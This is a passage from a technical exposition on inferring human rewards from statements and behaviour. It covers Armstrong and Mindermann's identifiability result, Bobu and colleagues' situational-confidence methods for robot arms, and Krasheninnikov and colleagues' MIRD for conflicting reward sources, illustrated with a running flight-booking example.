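They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. The planner p takes in a reward R and produces behaviour π, which they write as p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

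Suppose Alice always books the $1 flight. Perhaps she wants to save money and chooses well, or she doesn't care which flight she takes and books that one by reflex, or she wants to spend as much money and time as possible but always picks the worst option by her own standards. Under the Boltzmann model, her bookings can't rule out the last possibility. Reversing the signs of both the reward R and β leaves every probability unchanged, because (−β) · (−R) = β · R.

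In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, watching someone who chooses perfectly in enough different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about her reward. More observation can't help in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, because they assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward compatible with the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the maximum possible.

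The second part of the paper argues that the machine cannot rule out the perverse explanations by preferring simple ones. Any complete explanation of Alice's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The explanation that she books the $1 flight by reflex adds almost nothing to that minimum. The explanation that she wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option differs from the sensible one only by a sign change, so it is about equally simple.

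The sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the reflex because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment the paper cites, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is always more complicated, and their measure of simplicity depends on choosing a reasonable programming language.

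People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, and a machine needs some of them too.

### Can a stated goal supply the missing assumption?

Alice's statement can help the assistant work out what she wants only if the assistant assumes something about how her words relate to her wishes. Her bookings don't show whether she wants cheap flights or is bad at booking short ones. She has said she wants the shortest, but making a statement is also behaviour. A planner could make her say "the shortest" whatever she wanted, so without such an assumption the theorem applies to her words as well.

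A stated goal helps once the assistant assumes that people tend to state goals that would lead to results they like. Inverse reward design makes this assumption by giving β a positive value. If Alice asks for the shortest flight and books it, the assistant can then rule out the perverse explanation, because someone who wanted the longest flight would have been unlikely to ask for the shortest.

If she asks for the shortest flight and books the cheapest, trusting her words can make it more plausible that she books backwards, favoring the flights she likes least. Suppose the assistant considers the same three candidate rewards, with β at 0.1 for her statement, and allows a 1% chance that she books backwards, with β at −0.1 for her bookings. After she books the $1 flight once, there is a 31% chance that she wants exactly what she stated and books backwards. If the assistant had started with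 an even chance that she books backwards, the figure would be 92%. To avoid this conclusion, it must also assume that people very rarely choose the worst option on purpose.

That assumption doesn't cover ordinary biases, though few engineers would object to it. Alice may misread timetables, or she may ask for short flights because she thinks a busy person should. The assistant could ask her how reliable her choices are, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her answer wouldn't settle the matter either, because people's judgements about their own values and rationality change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. They cite an experiment in which some people reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. People also tend to overlook some of their own biases.

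So a stated goal can supply part of the missing assumption, provided the machine has an independent reason to trust it. In the worked example, the assistant assumed a 20% chance that the goal was wrong and a 5% chance of a standing bias. It could not have learned the ratio between those numbers by watching Alice book more cheap flights. Researchers can estimate such rates from tasks in which they already know what people want, as Booth and colleagues did for written rewards. Applying these rates to Alice assumes that she is like the people in the study. If she books cheap flights out of a thrifty habit that she would like to lose, calling the habit a bias is also partly a moral judgement.

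## When no candidate goal explains the demonstration

Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight and means it, but she books a two-hour flight for $6 instead of a one-hour flight for $9 because she can't stand the airport the shorter flight uses. What she said about time and money was right, but she never mentioned airports, and her assistant records only prices and durations.

The earlier test for an incomplete goal was whether some setting of the unmentioned weights makes the behaviour probable. The assistant can't run that test here because it has no weight for airports. It can treat the booking as a slip, or it can correct the goal by lowering the value placed on time, which would explain the two-hour flight. Both responses are mistakes. If it corrects the goal, it may book slower flights than she wants on routes where the airport isn't a problem.

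The next week, the two-hour flight costs $10. It is now slower and more expensive than the one-hour flight, and Alice books it again. No sensible trade-off between time and money explains this. The assistant won't notice the problem from the probabilities of the candidate rewards, because they add up to one even when every candidate explains her choice badly.

### Situational confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the machine estimate β along with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. For a demonstration ξ with feature counts φ(ξ), the joint update is:

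P(w, β | ξ) ∝ P(w, β) · exp(β · w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w, β), where Z(w, β) = Σ exp(β · w · φ(ξ′)), summing over every possible behaviour ξ′

If some candidate reward makes the behaviour a good choice, the posterior probability is highest for that reward with a high β. If the behaviour looks like a poor choice under every candidate, the probability moves to low values of β, which mean that the person chose almost at random. Bobu and colleagues call β the machine's *situational confidence* and interpret a low value under every candidate as a sign that the hypothesis space is missing something. They fix the scale of β by requiring the squares of the weights in each list to add up to one.

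For the flights, the three candidate rewards from before will do, since their weights all add up to 10. Suppose the assistant also considers three values of β, and all nine combinations start out equally likely, at 11% each. After Alice books the two-hour flight for $10, with the other three flights at their usual prices, the probabilities are:

| Candidate weights (dollar, hour) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
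|---|---|---|---|
| Time-minded (1, 9) | 29% | 26% | practically 0 |
| Middle (5, 5) | 23% | 5% | practically 0 |
| Cost-minded (9, 1) | 16% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

The lowest β now has 68% of the probability, and the highest has almost none. If she had booked the one-hour flight for $9, the highest β would have 39%.

Bobu and colleagues' example is a robot arm that moves a cup from a shelf to a table with a laptop on it. The robot's model uses three features: how efficiently the arm moves, how close the cup stays to the table and how far it stays from the laptop. The model includes 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. The researchers sampled 1,500 paths to approximate Z.

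They first gave the robot a perfect, computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table. The posterior peaked at the right weights and the highest β. A real person's less steady demonstration of the same task still led to the right weights, but with a lower β and less certainty. The last demonstration was also perfect, but it was meant to keep the cup away from the person's body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. The probability spread almost evenly over all 19 combinations of weights, at the lowest values of β. So the method could distinguish a clumsy demonstration involving a feature the robot had from a perfect demonstration involving one it lacked.

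### Tests on a robot arm

Twelve people then guided a real arm with seven joints, in four scenarios. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, a known feature, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. Combining all twelve still gave the right weights, but with those two included, β peaked at about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the good demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, confidence was low for every reward, as it should have been.

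The other two scenarios went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. In the last scenario, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path drops to the table at once and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Individual demonstrations therefore looked poor even though the robot's model included the relevant feature, but the robot reached the right answer when it used all twelve together.

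Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push a robot while it is working. The full update is too slow for this, so they estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, k is the number of dimensions it can vary in, λ is a constant for how much people mind effort, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and someone twists its wrist to keep a mug upright, which also lowers the arm slightly. A light downward push would have lowered the arm just as much, so the known feature doesn't account for most of her effort, and β̂ is low.

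With another twelve people, who each made a single push in each task, β̂ was significantly higher when the push concerned a feature the robot knew about. Pushes about unknown features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would learn things nobody meant to teach it. These recordings also gave the researchers a way to turn β̂ into p, the probability that the known features explain a push. The robot then updates its weights by:

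w′ = w + α · p · (φ_D − φ_R)

Here α is the learning rate, φ_R is the feature counts of the robot's planned path, and φ_D is the feature counts of the path after the push. When p is 1, this is the ordinary update, and when p is 0, the robot ignores the push.

A further study compared this rule with the ordinary one by having twelve people correct a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the relevant feature was missing from the robot's hypothesis space. The researchers showed each participant the path to aim for, and so knew what that person wanted. When the feature was missing, the new rule led to significantly less regret (p = 0.001), measured here as the gap in feature counts between the robot's path and the ideal one. When the feature was present, the new rule's extra caution made no significant difference to regret (p = 0.9991).

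### When the wrong goal fits

Bobu and colleagues say their method's biggest limitation is perhaps that a wrong reward can explain a person's input well enough to pass. Alice's first booking is an example. With weights that add up to 10 and β at 1, someone who valued an hour at $2 would book the two-hour flight for $6 on 96% of trips. If that reward is among the candidates, the assistant will have high situational confidence in it, even though it is wrong about Alice.

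Adding features can make this worse. If the assistant starts recording departure times, and the two-hour flight happens to leave last, a large enough preference for late departures would explain even the $10 booking. The more details the assistant records, the more likely it is that whichever flight Alice books will be the latest, the emptiest or the most extreme of the four in some other way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty for neural networks that learn rewards directly from raw measurements. From one demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop, such a network might learn to reward upright cups or curved paths instead.

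Bobu and colleagues see only one remedy, which is a larger and more varied set of inputs. Each input may fit some wrong reward, but eventually no single reward fits them all. Once Alice picks a morning flight from the airport she likes, a preference for late departures no longer explains her choices. Until then, the assistant will mistake the missing feature for noise or for a preference she doesn't have. Varying the circumstances helps more than repeating the same choice, as it did when the suspected cause was a standing bias.

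The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. If Alice books the two-hour flight for $10 ten times in a row, the share of the lowest β in the table's calculation rises only from 68% to 74%. The one-hour flight is cheaper and faster, so with any sensible weights the Boltzmann model gives it a higher probability than the flight she books. The model therefore can't give her choice a probability above one half, even if she makes it every time. A low β describes erratic choices, so it can't represent Alice's consistency, which is a good reason to suspect a missing feature or a fixed habit.

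### What to do with an unexplained input

Bobu and colleagues suggest several uses for low confidence. A robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask what they meant. A robot that assists people at close quarters could dismiss corrections it can't explain. Their experiments test only the cautious response, in which the robot learns little from such an input.

The case for caution is that the robot can't learn the right lesson anyway, so it should at least avoid the wrong ones. The study supports this. Participants reported significantly less unintended learning with the new rule, including less need to undo their own corrections. Neither rule could have taught the robot a missing feature, though, and participants saw no significant difference in whether it had understood them or done the task the way they wanted.

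A cautious assistant can also learn too little from a demonstration. The $10 booking raises the probability of the time-minded reward from 33% to only 55% when the assistant estimates β, but would raise it to 83% with β fixed at 0.1. Alice really is in a hurry, so the assistant with fixed β, which trusts her choice more, would have come closer to the truth about time, though it would still have learned nothing about the airport.

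An assistant that dismisses each unexplained booking as it arrives does more harm later, because it will treat her hundredth refusal of the $9 flight like the first and keep offering it. The dismissed bookings are its best evidence that a feature is missing, and together they could show which one, since every flight she refused used the same airport. The assistant should therefore change the weights on price and time only a little, but keep a record of each unexplained booking and look for the reason behind it.

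*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies this to robots that help a person steer. When none of the goals a robot knows can explain the person's input, it hands back control, watches the person finish the task and adds the new goal to its list. In a user study, this approach outperformed earlier methods on unfamiliar tasks and still performed well on familiar ones.

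### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a new kind of teaching, called *feature traces*, when its confidence β̂ falls below a threshold. The person guides the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, for example, she starts with the arm over the laptop and moves it away, in several directions and from several heights.

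She doesn't have to give any numerical values. The robot assumes only that the feature decreases along each trace, with some noise, so every pair of positions on the trace is a comparison. An average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which makes 741 pairs. A neural network learns to predict the comparisons with the Boltzmann model, using the amount of the feature in place of the reward.

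The robot adds the learned feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to set the weight. Alice could teach her assistant in much the same way, by ranking some flights by airport, from the one she dislikes most to the one she likes best, and ignoring price and time.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with a neural network that learned from full demonstrations and also had the known features. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or ten demonstrations (p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more positions. The resulting paths also scored better over 100 pairs of start and end points.

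Twelve people new to the method then each taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor, giving ten traces per feature. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096). Rewards that used the novices' features still beat the network trained on an expert's physical demonstrations, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights. All twelve had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who grabs a robot's arm because its movements make her uncomfortable may not know how to demonstrate "comfort" from high to low. The 2022 paper extended the method to robots that start with no features. The method beat the network in most tests, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

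A feature is often easier to name than to demonstrate. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which gives a conversational correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a language model. The model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to all electronics and remove features that no longer seem relevant. FLEX then uses demonstrations to set the features' weights. In seven simulated scenarios, FLEX earned rewards between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible, while a method that could only add features earned between 0.59 and 1.00. Twelve study participants rated FLEX significantly higher than that method for performance and for understanding what they meant.

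FLEX relies on the language model's common sense and acknowledges that this breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If Alice says "not that airport", the model might reasonably infer that she objects to all crowded airports. That inference will be wrong if she avoids this one because her former husband works there.

### Reading gaps from variation

FLEX and feature traces start from a correction that somebody has made. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for gaps in the demonstrations themselves. They give each feature its own rationality coefficient, which stands for how much attention the demonstrator paid to it:

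P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + βₙwₙφₙ(ξ))

If βᵢ is zero, the weight wᵢ has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to feature i or was too busy with other features to show what she wanted.

Merker and colleagues rely on people tending to handle a feature consistently when they attend to it. They simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot compares the variation in the real demonstrations with these two patterns to infer which features the person probably neglected. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names what it is unsure about, for example its distance from the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It weights all the demonstrations, old and new, by what the person was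 probably attending to.

In simulation, the demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features the method identified recovered the true reward better than asking about random features, whichever feature the demonstrator neglected.

In a study with a real robot arm, twelve people gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. When requesting them, the robot either said nothing about its uncertainty, showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. The behaviour got worse by 0.018 when the robot said nothing about its uncertainty, and by 0.016 when it showed its path.

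These effects are small, and the gain depends on the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name made the behaviour worse by 0.017. When all three conditions used the same weighting, the differences were no longer significant. So naming a feature may help mainly because the robot then knows what the person was attending to and can weight their demonstrations accordingly. The robot always named the right feature in this study, but it wouldn't always do so in practice. Even so, some people took uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved as far away from it as they could. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

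In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two paths instead of demonstrating again. It keeps what it learned about the features people demonstrated well and discards what it inferred about the neglected ones. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. Among twelve participants, discarding the unreliable inferences and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward. However, when the robot wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it discards good information and has to ask for it again.

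Both methods need a list of candidate features that includes the one the person cares about. If Alice's assistant recorded airports, the pattern in her bookings would be easy to find, because their prices and durations vary but none uses the airport she dislikes. If the assistant doesn't record airports, it can't measure how they vary, and its only clue is that her bookings make no sense.

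## When both sources are trusted too much

Estimating β gives a machine some protection when no candidate reward explains what a person did, but many methods fix β in advance. Metz and colleagues, for example, made it infinite in their baseline experiments, which treats the person as a perfect chooser. If Alice asks for the shortest flight and then books the cheapest, an assistant that puts a high β on both signals will become almost certain of a reward that explains neither.

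### Near-certainty from an almost impossible pair

At β = 0.1, multiplying the likelihoods of Alice's statement and her booking gave the middle reward a probability of 90%. The same calculation at β = 1, with the same three equally likely candidates, gives:

| Candidate weights (dollar, hour) | Chance of choosing the $9 flight | Chance of choosing the $1 flight | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
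| Time-minded (1, 9) | 99.8% | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 |
| Middle (5, 5) | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | practically 100% |
| Cost-minded (9, 1) | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | 99.3% | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 |

The other two candidates are left with a combined probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. Yet under the middle reward, Alice would make this pair of choices only about once in 10¹³ tries. Someone picking flights at random would make them one time in 16, so random picking makes her choices roughly 700 billion times more likely than the reward the assistant has settled on does. As before, the middle reward comes out ahead only because two moderate mistakes are more likely than one very large one.

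Very small products of the two sources' likelihoods are a sign that the sources conflict, but the last step of Bayes' rule removes this sign. It divides the products by their total, so the posterior adds up to one whether that total is 0.9 or 10⁻¹³. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the usual result of multiplying two conflicting likelihoods as "garbage after normalization".

The assistant doesn't become more cautious as it sees more bookings. After three bookings of the $1 flight, it still assigns 98% probability to the middle reward. After a fourth booking just like the first three, it assigns 99.998% to the cost-minded reward.

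### Keeping options open

Krasheninnikov and colleagues start from two rewards that separate methods have inferred, such as one from Alice's words and one from her past bookings. If the two conflict, at least one method relies on a bad assumption and has inferred the wrong reward with high confidence. A better model of the person would help, but a perfect one is very hard to get, so they want the machine to fall back on a broader set of possible rewards and stay uncertain about which is true.

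How broad the set should be depends on what the machine will do with it. The machine considered here must act while it is still learning. A household robot, for example, should be able to bake a cake before it knows how its owner likes the walls painted. It should earn what reward it can now, ask useful questions, and avoid ruining its chances of pursuing the true reward once it knows more.

For the last of these they adapt *attainable utility preservation*, a method from Turner and colleagues. It measures how much an action a, taken in situation s, reduces what the machine could still achieve under each possible reward R:

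Impact(s, a) = the average over R of max(Q_R(s, wait) − Q_R(s, a), 0)

Here Q_R is the best long-run score available under R after the action. The machine picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a), where λ sets the weight on keeping options open. The original method subtracted the penalty from the reward, which discourages any plan containing an irreversible step. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead apply the penalty only when the machine chooses its next action, so it can begin such a plan and stop just before the step that would close off an option.

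Suppose the assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to be time-minded or cost-minded, and that tickets are non-refundable. If it waits, it can still get her the best flight under either reward, which scores −18. Buying the $9 flight loses nothing if she is time-minded and 64 points if she is cost-minded, an average of 32. The five-hour flight for $2 has the smallest average loss, 17 points. With λ at 1, the assistant should wait and find out more, provided the delay loses fewer than 17 points. An assistant that is certain of the middle reward expects no loss from buying the five-hour flight, so it buys one immediately.

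### Four requirements

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four properties that the broader set should have.

The set should allow for errors in single weights. Alice's statement may give the right weight for dollars and her bookings the right weight for hours, or the other way round. If each weight can be wrong independently, every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other should get some probability. For the flights, this adds two mixed rewards to the original pair. One subtracts 1 point per dollar and 1 per hour, and the other subtracts 9 for each. Under both, an hour is worth $1 and the five-hour flight for $2 scores highest.

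None of those four rewards makes the two-hour flight for $6 the best choice, so the set should also cover all the trade-offs between the inputs. Alice's words imply that an hour is worth $9 to her, and her bookings imply 11 cents. If the true value could be anywhere between, any of the four flights could be the right one, and the assistant should check with her before buying.

But the set should also be informative about what the inputs agree on. If both rewards would have a robot use soap when it washes dishes, the robot shouldn't need to ask about soap. This requirement comes in three strengths. The strong version preserves agreement on any single feature. The medium version preserves agreement only when the two inputs lead to the same behaviour in every respect, and the weak version only when all the mixed rewards lead to that behaviour too.

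Finally, the set should be balanced, so that a reward drawn from it leads to each input's behaviour about equally often. Otherwise one input can count for more just because its numbers are bigger. Multiplying both of Alice's stated weights by ten wouldn't change which flight is best, so it shouldn't give her statement more influence.

Allowing for errors conflicts with preserving agreement. To allow for mistakes in both inputs, the set of possible rewards must include some that neither input would have led to, and then the machine can't rely on what the inputs have in common. But if both inputs agree on something wrong, strictly preserving their agreement prevents the machine from correcting the mistake.

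### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Their main method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* or MIRD, works with behaviour instead of with the weights. It treats each input reward as something that produces good behaviour for one of two tasks, as inverse reward design does for a single task. To draw one reward from the set, the machine:

1. picks a mixing weight b between 0 and 1 at random;
2. simulates many runs of behaviour, each with a chance b of pursuing the first reward and 1 − b of pursuing the second;
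3. uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a single reward to all the runs, as though one person had produced them.

The method repeats this to build up the set. In the experiments, about 41% of the draws of b fell within 0.1 of either end of its range, 0 or 1, so many sampled rewards closely resemble one input.

The method comes with a guarantee, which is that acting on any sampled reward does at least as well, by the true reward, as acting on the worse of the two inputs. The proof is short. The fitting step finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average feature counts as the simulated runs. If F₁ and F₂ are the feature counts that the two inputs lead to, the sampled reward leads to b · F₁ + (1 − b) · F₂. The true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, so the true score is:

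w · F = b · (w · F₁) + (1 − b) · (w · F₂)

This is an average of the two inputs' true scores, so it can't be lower than the lower of the two. Suppose Alice really is time-minded and the assistant acts noisily, following the Boltzmann model with β = 0.1. Following her stated reward would score about −21 on average, and following the reward from her bookings would score about −68. Following a reward sampled with b at one half would score about −45.

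For the same reason, no sampled reward can do better than the better input. If Alice's true reward is the middle one, because she exaggerated both her hurry and her thrift, each input and every mixture scores about −44 to −46, while the five-hour flight scores −35. Multiplying the likelihoods would have led to that flight, but with far more confidence than the evidence justified.

The guarantee holds only if the machine acts with the same amount of noise that the fitting step assumed and has enough simulated runs for their average to be close to the exact mixture. It also covers only the environment in which the machine ran the simulations. In the flight example, with b at one half and β at 0.1, the reward that reproduces the mixture *adds* about 1.7 points for each dollar spent and 1.8 for each hour in the air. The earlier average of the two flights Alice chose led to the same strange preference,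 for the same reason. On this route the fitted reward does no more harm than the guarantee allows, but on a route with a one-hour flight for $1 and a twelve-hour flight for $12, it would favour the second, which neither input would do. A prior could forbid such rewards, but then the fit would no longer match the mixture and the guarantee would not hold.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues distinguish the two uses. A machine that will stay in the same kitchen needs only rewards that produce the right behaviour there, but if it will move to a new kitchen, its set of rewards must contain the true one. This is because two rewards that produce identical results in the first kitchen may produce different results in the second.

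A variant for this purpose, MIRD-IF (for "independent features"), simulates behaviour from all the mixed rewards instead of only the two inputs. In the flights example, an equal mixture of the four rewards gives a fitted reward that subtracts about 1.3 points per dollar and 1.1 per hour, so the assistant again prefers to save both money and time. MIRD-IF needs more computation, because the number of mixed rewards doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ. Ten such features give 1,024 rewards, and twenty give more than a million. Its guarantee is also weaker, because the same proof shows only that a sampled reward does no worse than the worst of the mixed rewards, which may be worse than both inputs.

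### Adding, averaging and other shortcuts

The simplest alternative is to add the two rewards. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) does this with an instruction and a reward inferred from the state of a room. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still intact although she has been walking around the room, so the robot infers that she cares about it. The robot pursues the inferred reward plus the specified reward weighted by λ, and reaches the door without breaking the vase.

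Adding the two sources works here because each supplies a weight that the other leaves out. Shah and colleagues recognise that the sources will often conflict, since a reward inferred from the present state tends to favour keeping things as they are, while people usually give instructions to change something. The researchers tuned λ, and suggest that the robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her.

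They also tried a version that looks more principled, which treats the specified reward as the centre of a bell-shaped prior and then updates on the state of the room. The two versions performed very similarly, though there was some evidence that adding was slightly more robust. They point out that the prior is wrong anyway, because it assumes that what Alice wanted while using the room probably resembles what she asks for now, but people ask for things they don't already have.

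For Alice's flights, adding the two rewards gives −10 per dollar and −10 per hour, so the assistant again books the $2, five-hour flight. If her stated weights were ten times larger, the sum would be −19 per dollar and −91 per hour, and the assistant would book the $9 flight. Adding can also lose something both rewards agree on. Suppose the $1 and $9 flights include baggage and the $2 flight doesn't. Either reward alone would get Alice a flight with baggage, but the original sum would still select the $2 flight.

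A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding rewards when they belong to different people and are all correct, because adding them then leads to outcomes that nobody could improve for one person without making another worse off. Neither condition holds here, because Alice is one person and at least one of her two rewards is wrong. Weighting each reward by how certain the machine is of it doesn't solve this, because the machine may be more certain of the wrong one. Metz and colleagues, who tried such weights alongside plain averages, warn that the certainty estimates may be badly calibrated.

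Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared their two methods with adding the two input rewards and with four other shortcuts. The first assumes that each input is the true reward plus normally distributed random errors. The second blends the two inputs in random proportions, and the third does the same with all the mixed rewards. The fourth keeps the mixed rewards themselves and treats them as equally likely.

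| Method | Preserves agreement | Allows for errors in single weights | Covers trade-offs in between | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | Medium | No | No | No |
| Bell-shaped errors | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blends of the two inputs | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Blends of all mixed rewards | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Mixed rewards, equally likely | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
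| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method has all the desired properties, and those that allow for errors in single weights preserve at most the weak form of agreement. Some entries also make a method look better than it is. The bell-shaped method covers every reward in principle, but for the flights it puts each of Alice's two inputs 5.7 standard deviations from the centre, so in practice it rules both out. Blends of the two inputs are better than their entry suggests when only price and time matter, since they cover every value of an hour between 11 cents and $9. They fall short with three or more features because all the trade-offs have to move together.

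### The cooking experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested all seven methods in a small grid-world kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone, so making dough uses up flour that the robot might have needed for pasta. The robot chose its actions with the modified option-preserving rule, and the researchers repeated each test with five random seeds.

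In the first test, one input gave 3 points for cake and nothing for toast, and the other gave 3 for toast and nothing for cake. Both gave 1 point for pasta. If either input could be wrong about any single weight, perhaps neither cake nor toast is worth anything and Alice wants pasta, so the robot should leave the flour unused. It did so with MIRD-IF, bell-shaped errors, blends of all the mixed rewards, and the mixed rewards themselves. With MIRD and with blends of the two inputs, it made dough. With addition, it went on to make a finished dish, because a single reward gives it no reason to keep other options open.

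The second test used the same kitchen and numbers but a different standard of success. Following either input alone would lead the robot to make cake or toast, never pasta. If cake or toast is the right choice, the robot should make dough, which is useful for both. The methods that had failed the first test passed this one, while those that had protected the flour were too cautious.

So the inputs alone don't determine whether to make the dough. Someone has to decide what kind of mistake is likely. If people tend to get single weights wrong, the flour is worth saving, but if each source is a reasonable guide to behaviour and only one of them applies today, saving it wastes time. An engineer who picks MIRD or MIRD-IF is making an assumption about which mistake is likely, even if she doesn't realise it.

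When both inputs favoured cake, every method made a cake except the one that assumed bell-shaped errors. One reward, inferred from a cake already in the kitchen, gave cake a weight of about 0.1, and the other gave it 1. The bell-shaped method averaged these to 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the robot made nothing to keep open the option of no more cake.

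The last test measured balance between the two inputs. One gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. The robot should make dough and then stop, however few points cake earned. Adding the two rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF led to toast least often, and MIRD was the more robust of the two. MIRD-IF leans slightly towards toast because two of the four mixed rewards it uses lead to toast and only one leads to cake.

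Both methods sometimes left the robot doing nothing, for a reason similar to the cause of the strange weights in the flights example. If all the simulated runs in one draw make toast, the fitting step may produce a dislike of cake and dough as well as a liking for toast. The robot then avoids dough in case Alice dislikes it.

### From a toy kitchen to real use

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the kitchen a toy environment, and their method depends on that simplicity. It requires a list of every possible situation and the results of every action, and it assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. Each draw requires solving an inverse reinforcement learning problem, which could be prohibitively slow with a large neural network. The main reason for covering the trade-offs between the inputs is to help a machine choose its questions, but the researchers did not test how well the sets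 do this.

MIRD also takes each input as a single reward, with no record of the evidence behind it. A reward inferred from one hurried booking counts as much as one inferred from a hundred bookings, unless someone adjusts the distribution of b by hand.

A larger and more recent experiment on misplaced trust tested the product of likelihoods, not MIRD. Baur and colleagues let their method assume that demonstrators had a β of 10 when the true value was 0.1. Even with three other kinds of feedback to correct it, the method kept at most half of its performance on two of three grids and 77% on the third. Learning from the bad demonstrations alone was worse on the first two grids, where it kept 19% and 10%. Misjudging all four kinds of feedback at once left between 43% and 56%, so on those two grids it did about as much damage as misjudging only the demonstrations. Other evidence can evidently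 offset some misplaced trust. But the errors in this experiment were random, while Alice's statement and booking each point firmly in one direction.

### Letting one source lose

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone inferred rewards. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review about 50 years of work on what happens when two sources of information suggest very different values for the same quantity. With the usual normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the estimate is a compromise, even if it is far from any value that either source supports. *Heavy-tailed* distributions allow for an occasional very large error. With these, as the conflict grows, the estimate typically moves towards one source, and the other loses some or all of its influence.

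In a simple example, Alice's words put the weight on a dollar at −1 and her bookings put it at −9. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint of −5 is about nine million times as probable as either source's value. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71, and it would be just as narrow if the sources had given −4.9 and −5.1. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, each source's value is about 4.4 times as probable as the midpoint. The posterior then has two peaks, and the gap between them shows that the sources disagree.

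If only one source has heavy tails, the model ends up ignoring that source, so whoever chooses the tails decides in advance which source the model will discount when the two conflict. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the available theory does not begin to cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. In *Robustness Against Conflicting Prior Information in Regression*, Gagnon has since studied heavy-tailed priors for regression, where they reduce the influence of prior beliefs that conflict with the data.

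A choice among four flights has no tails in this sense, but a small change to the Boltzmann model has much the same effect. The assistant assumes that with probability ε, Alice's choice is completely random:

P′(c | R) = (1 − ε) · P(c | R) + ε / 4

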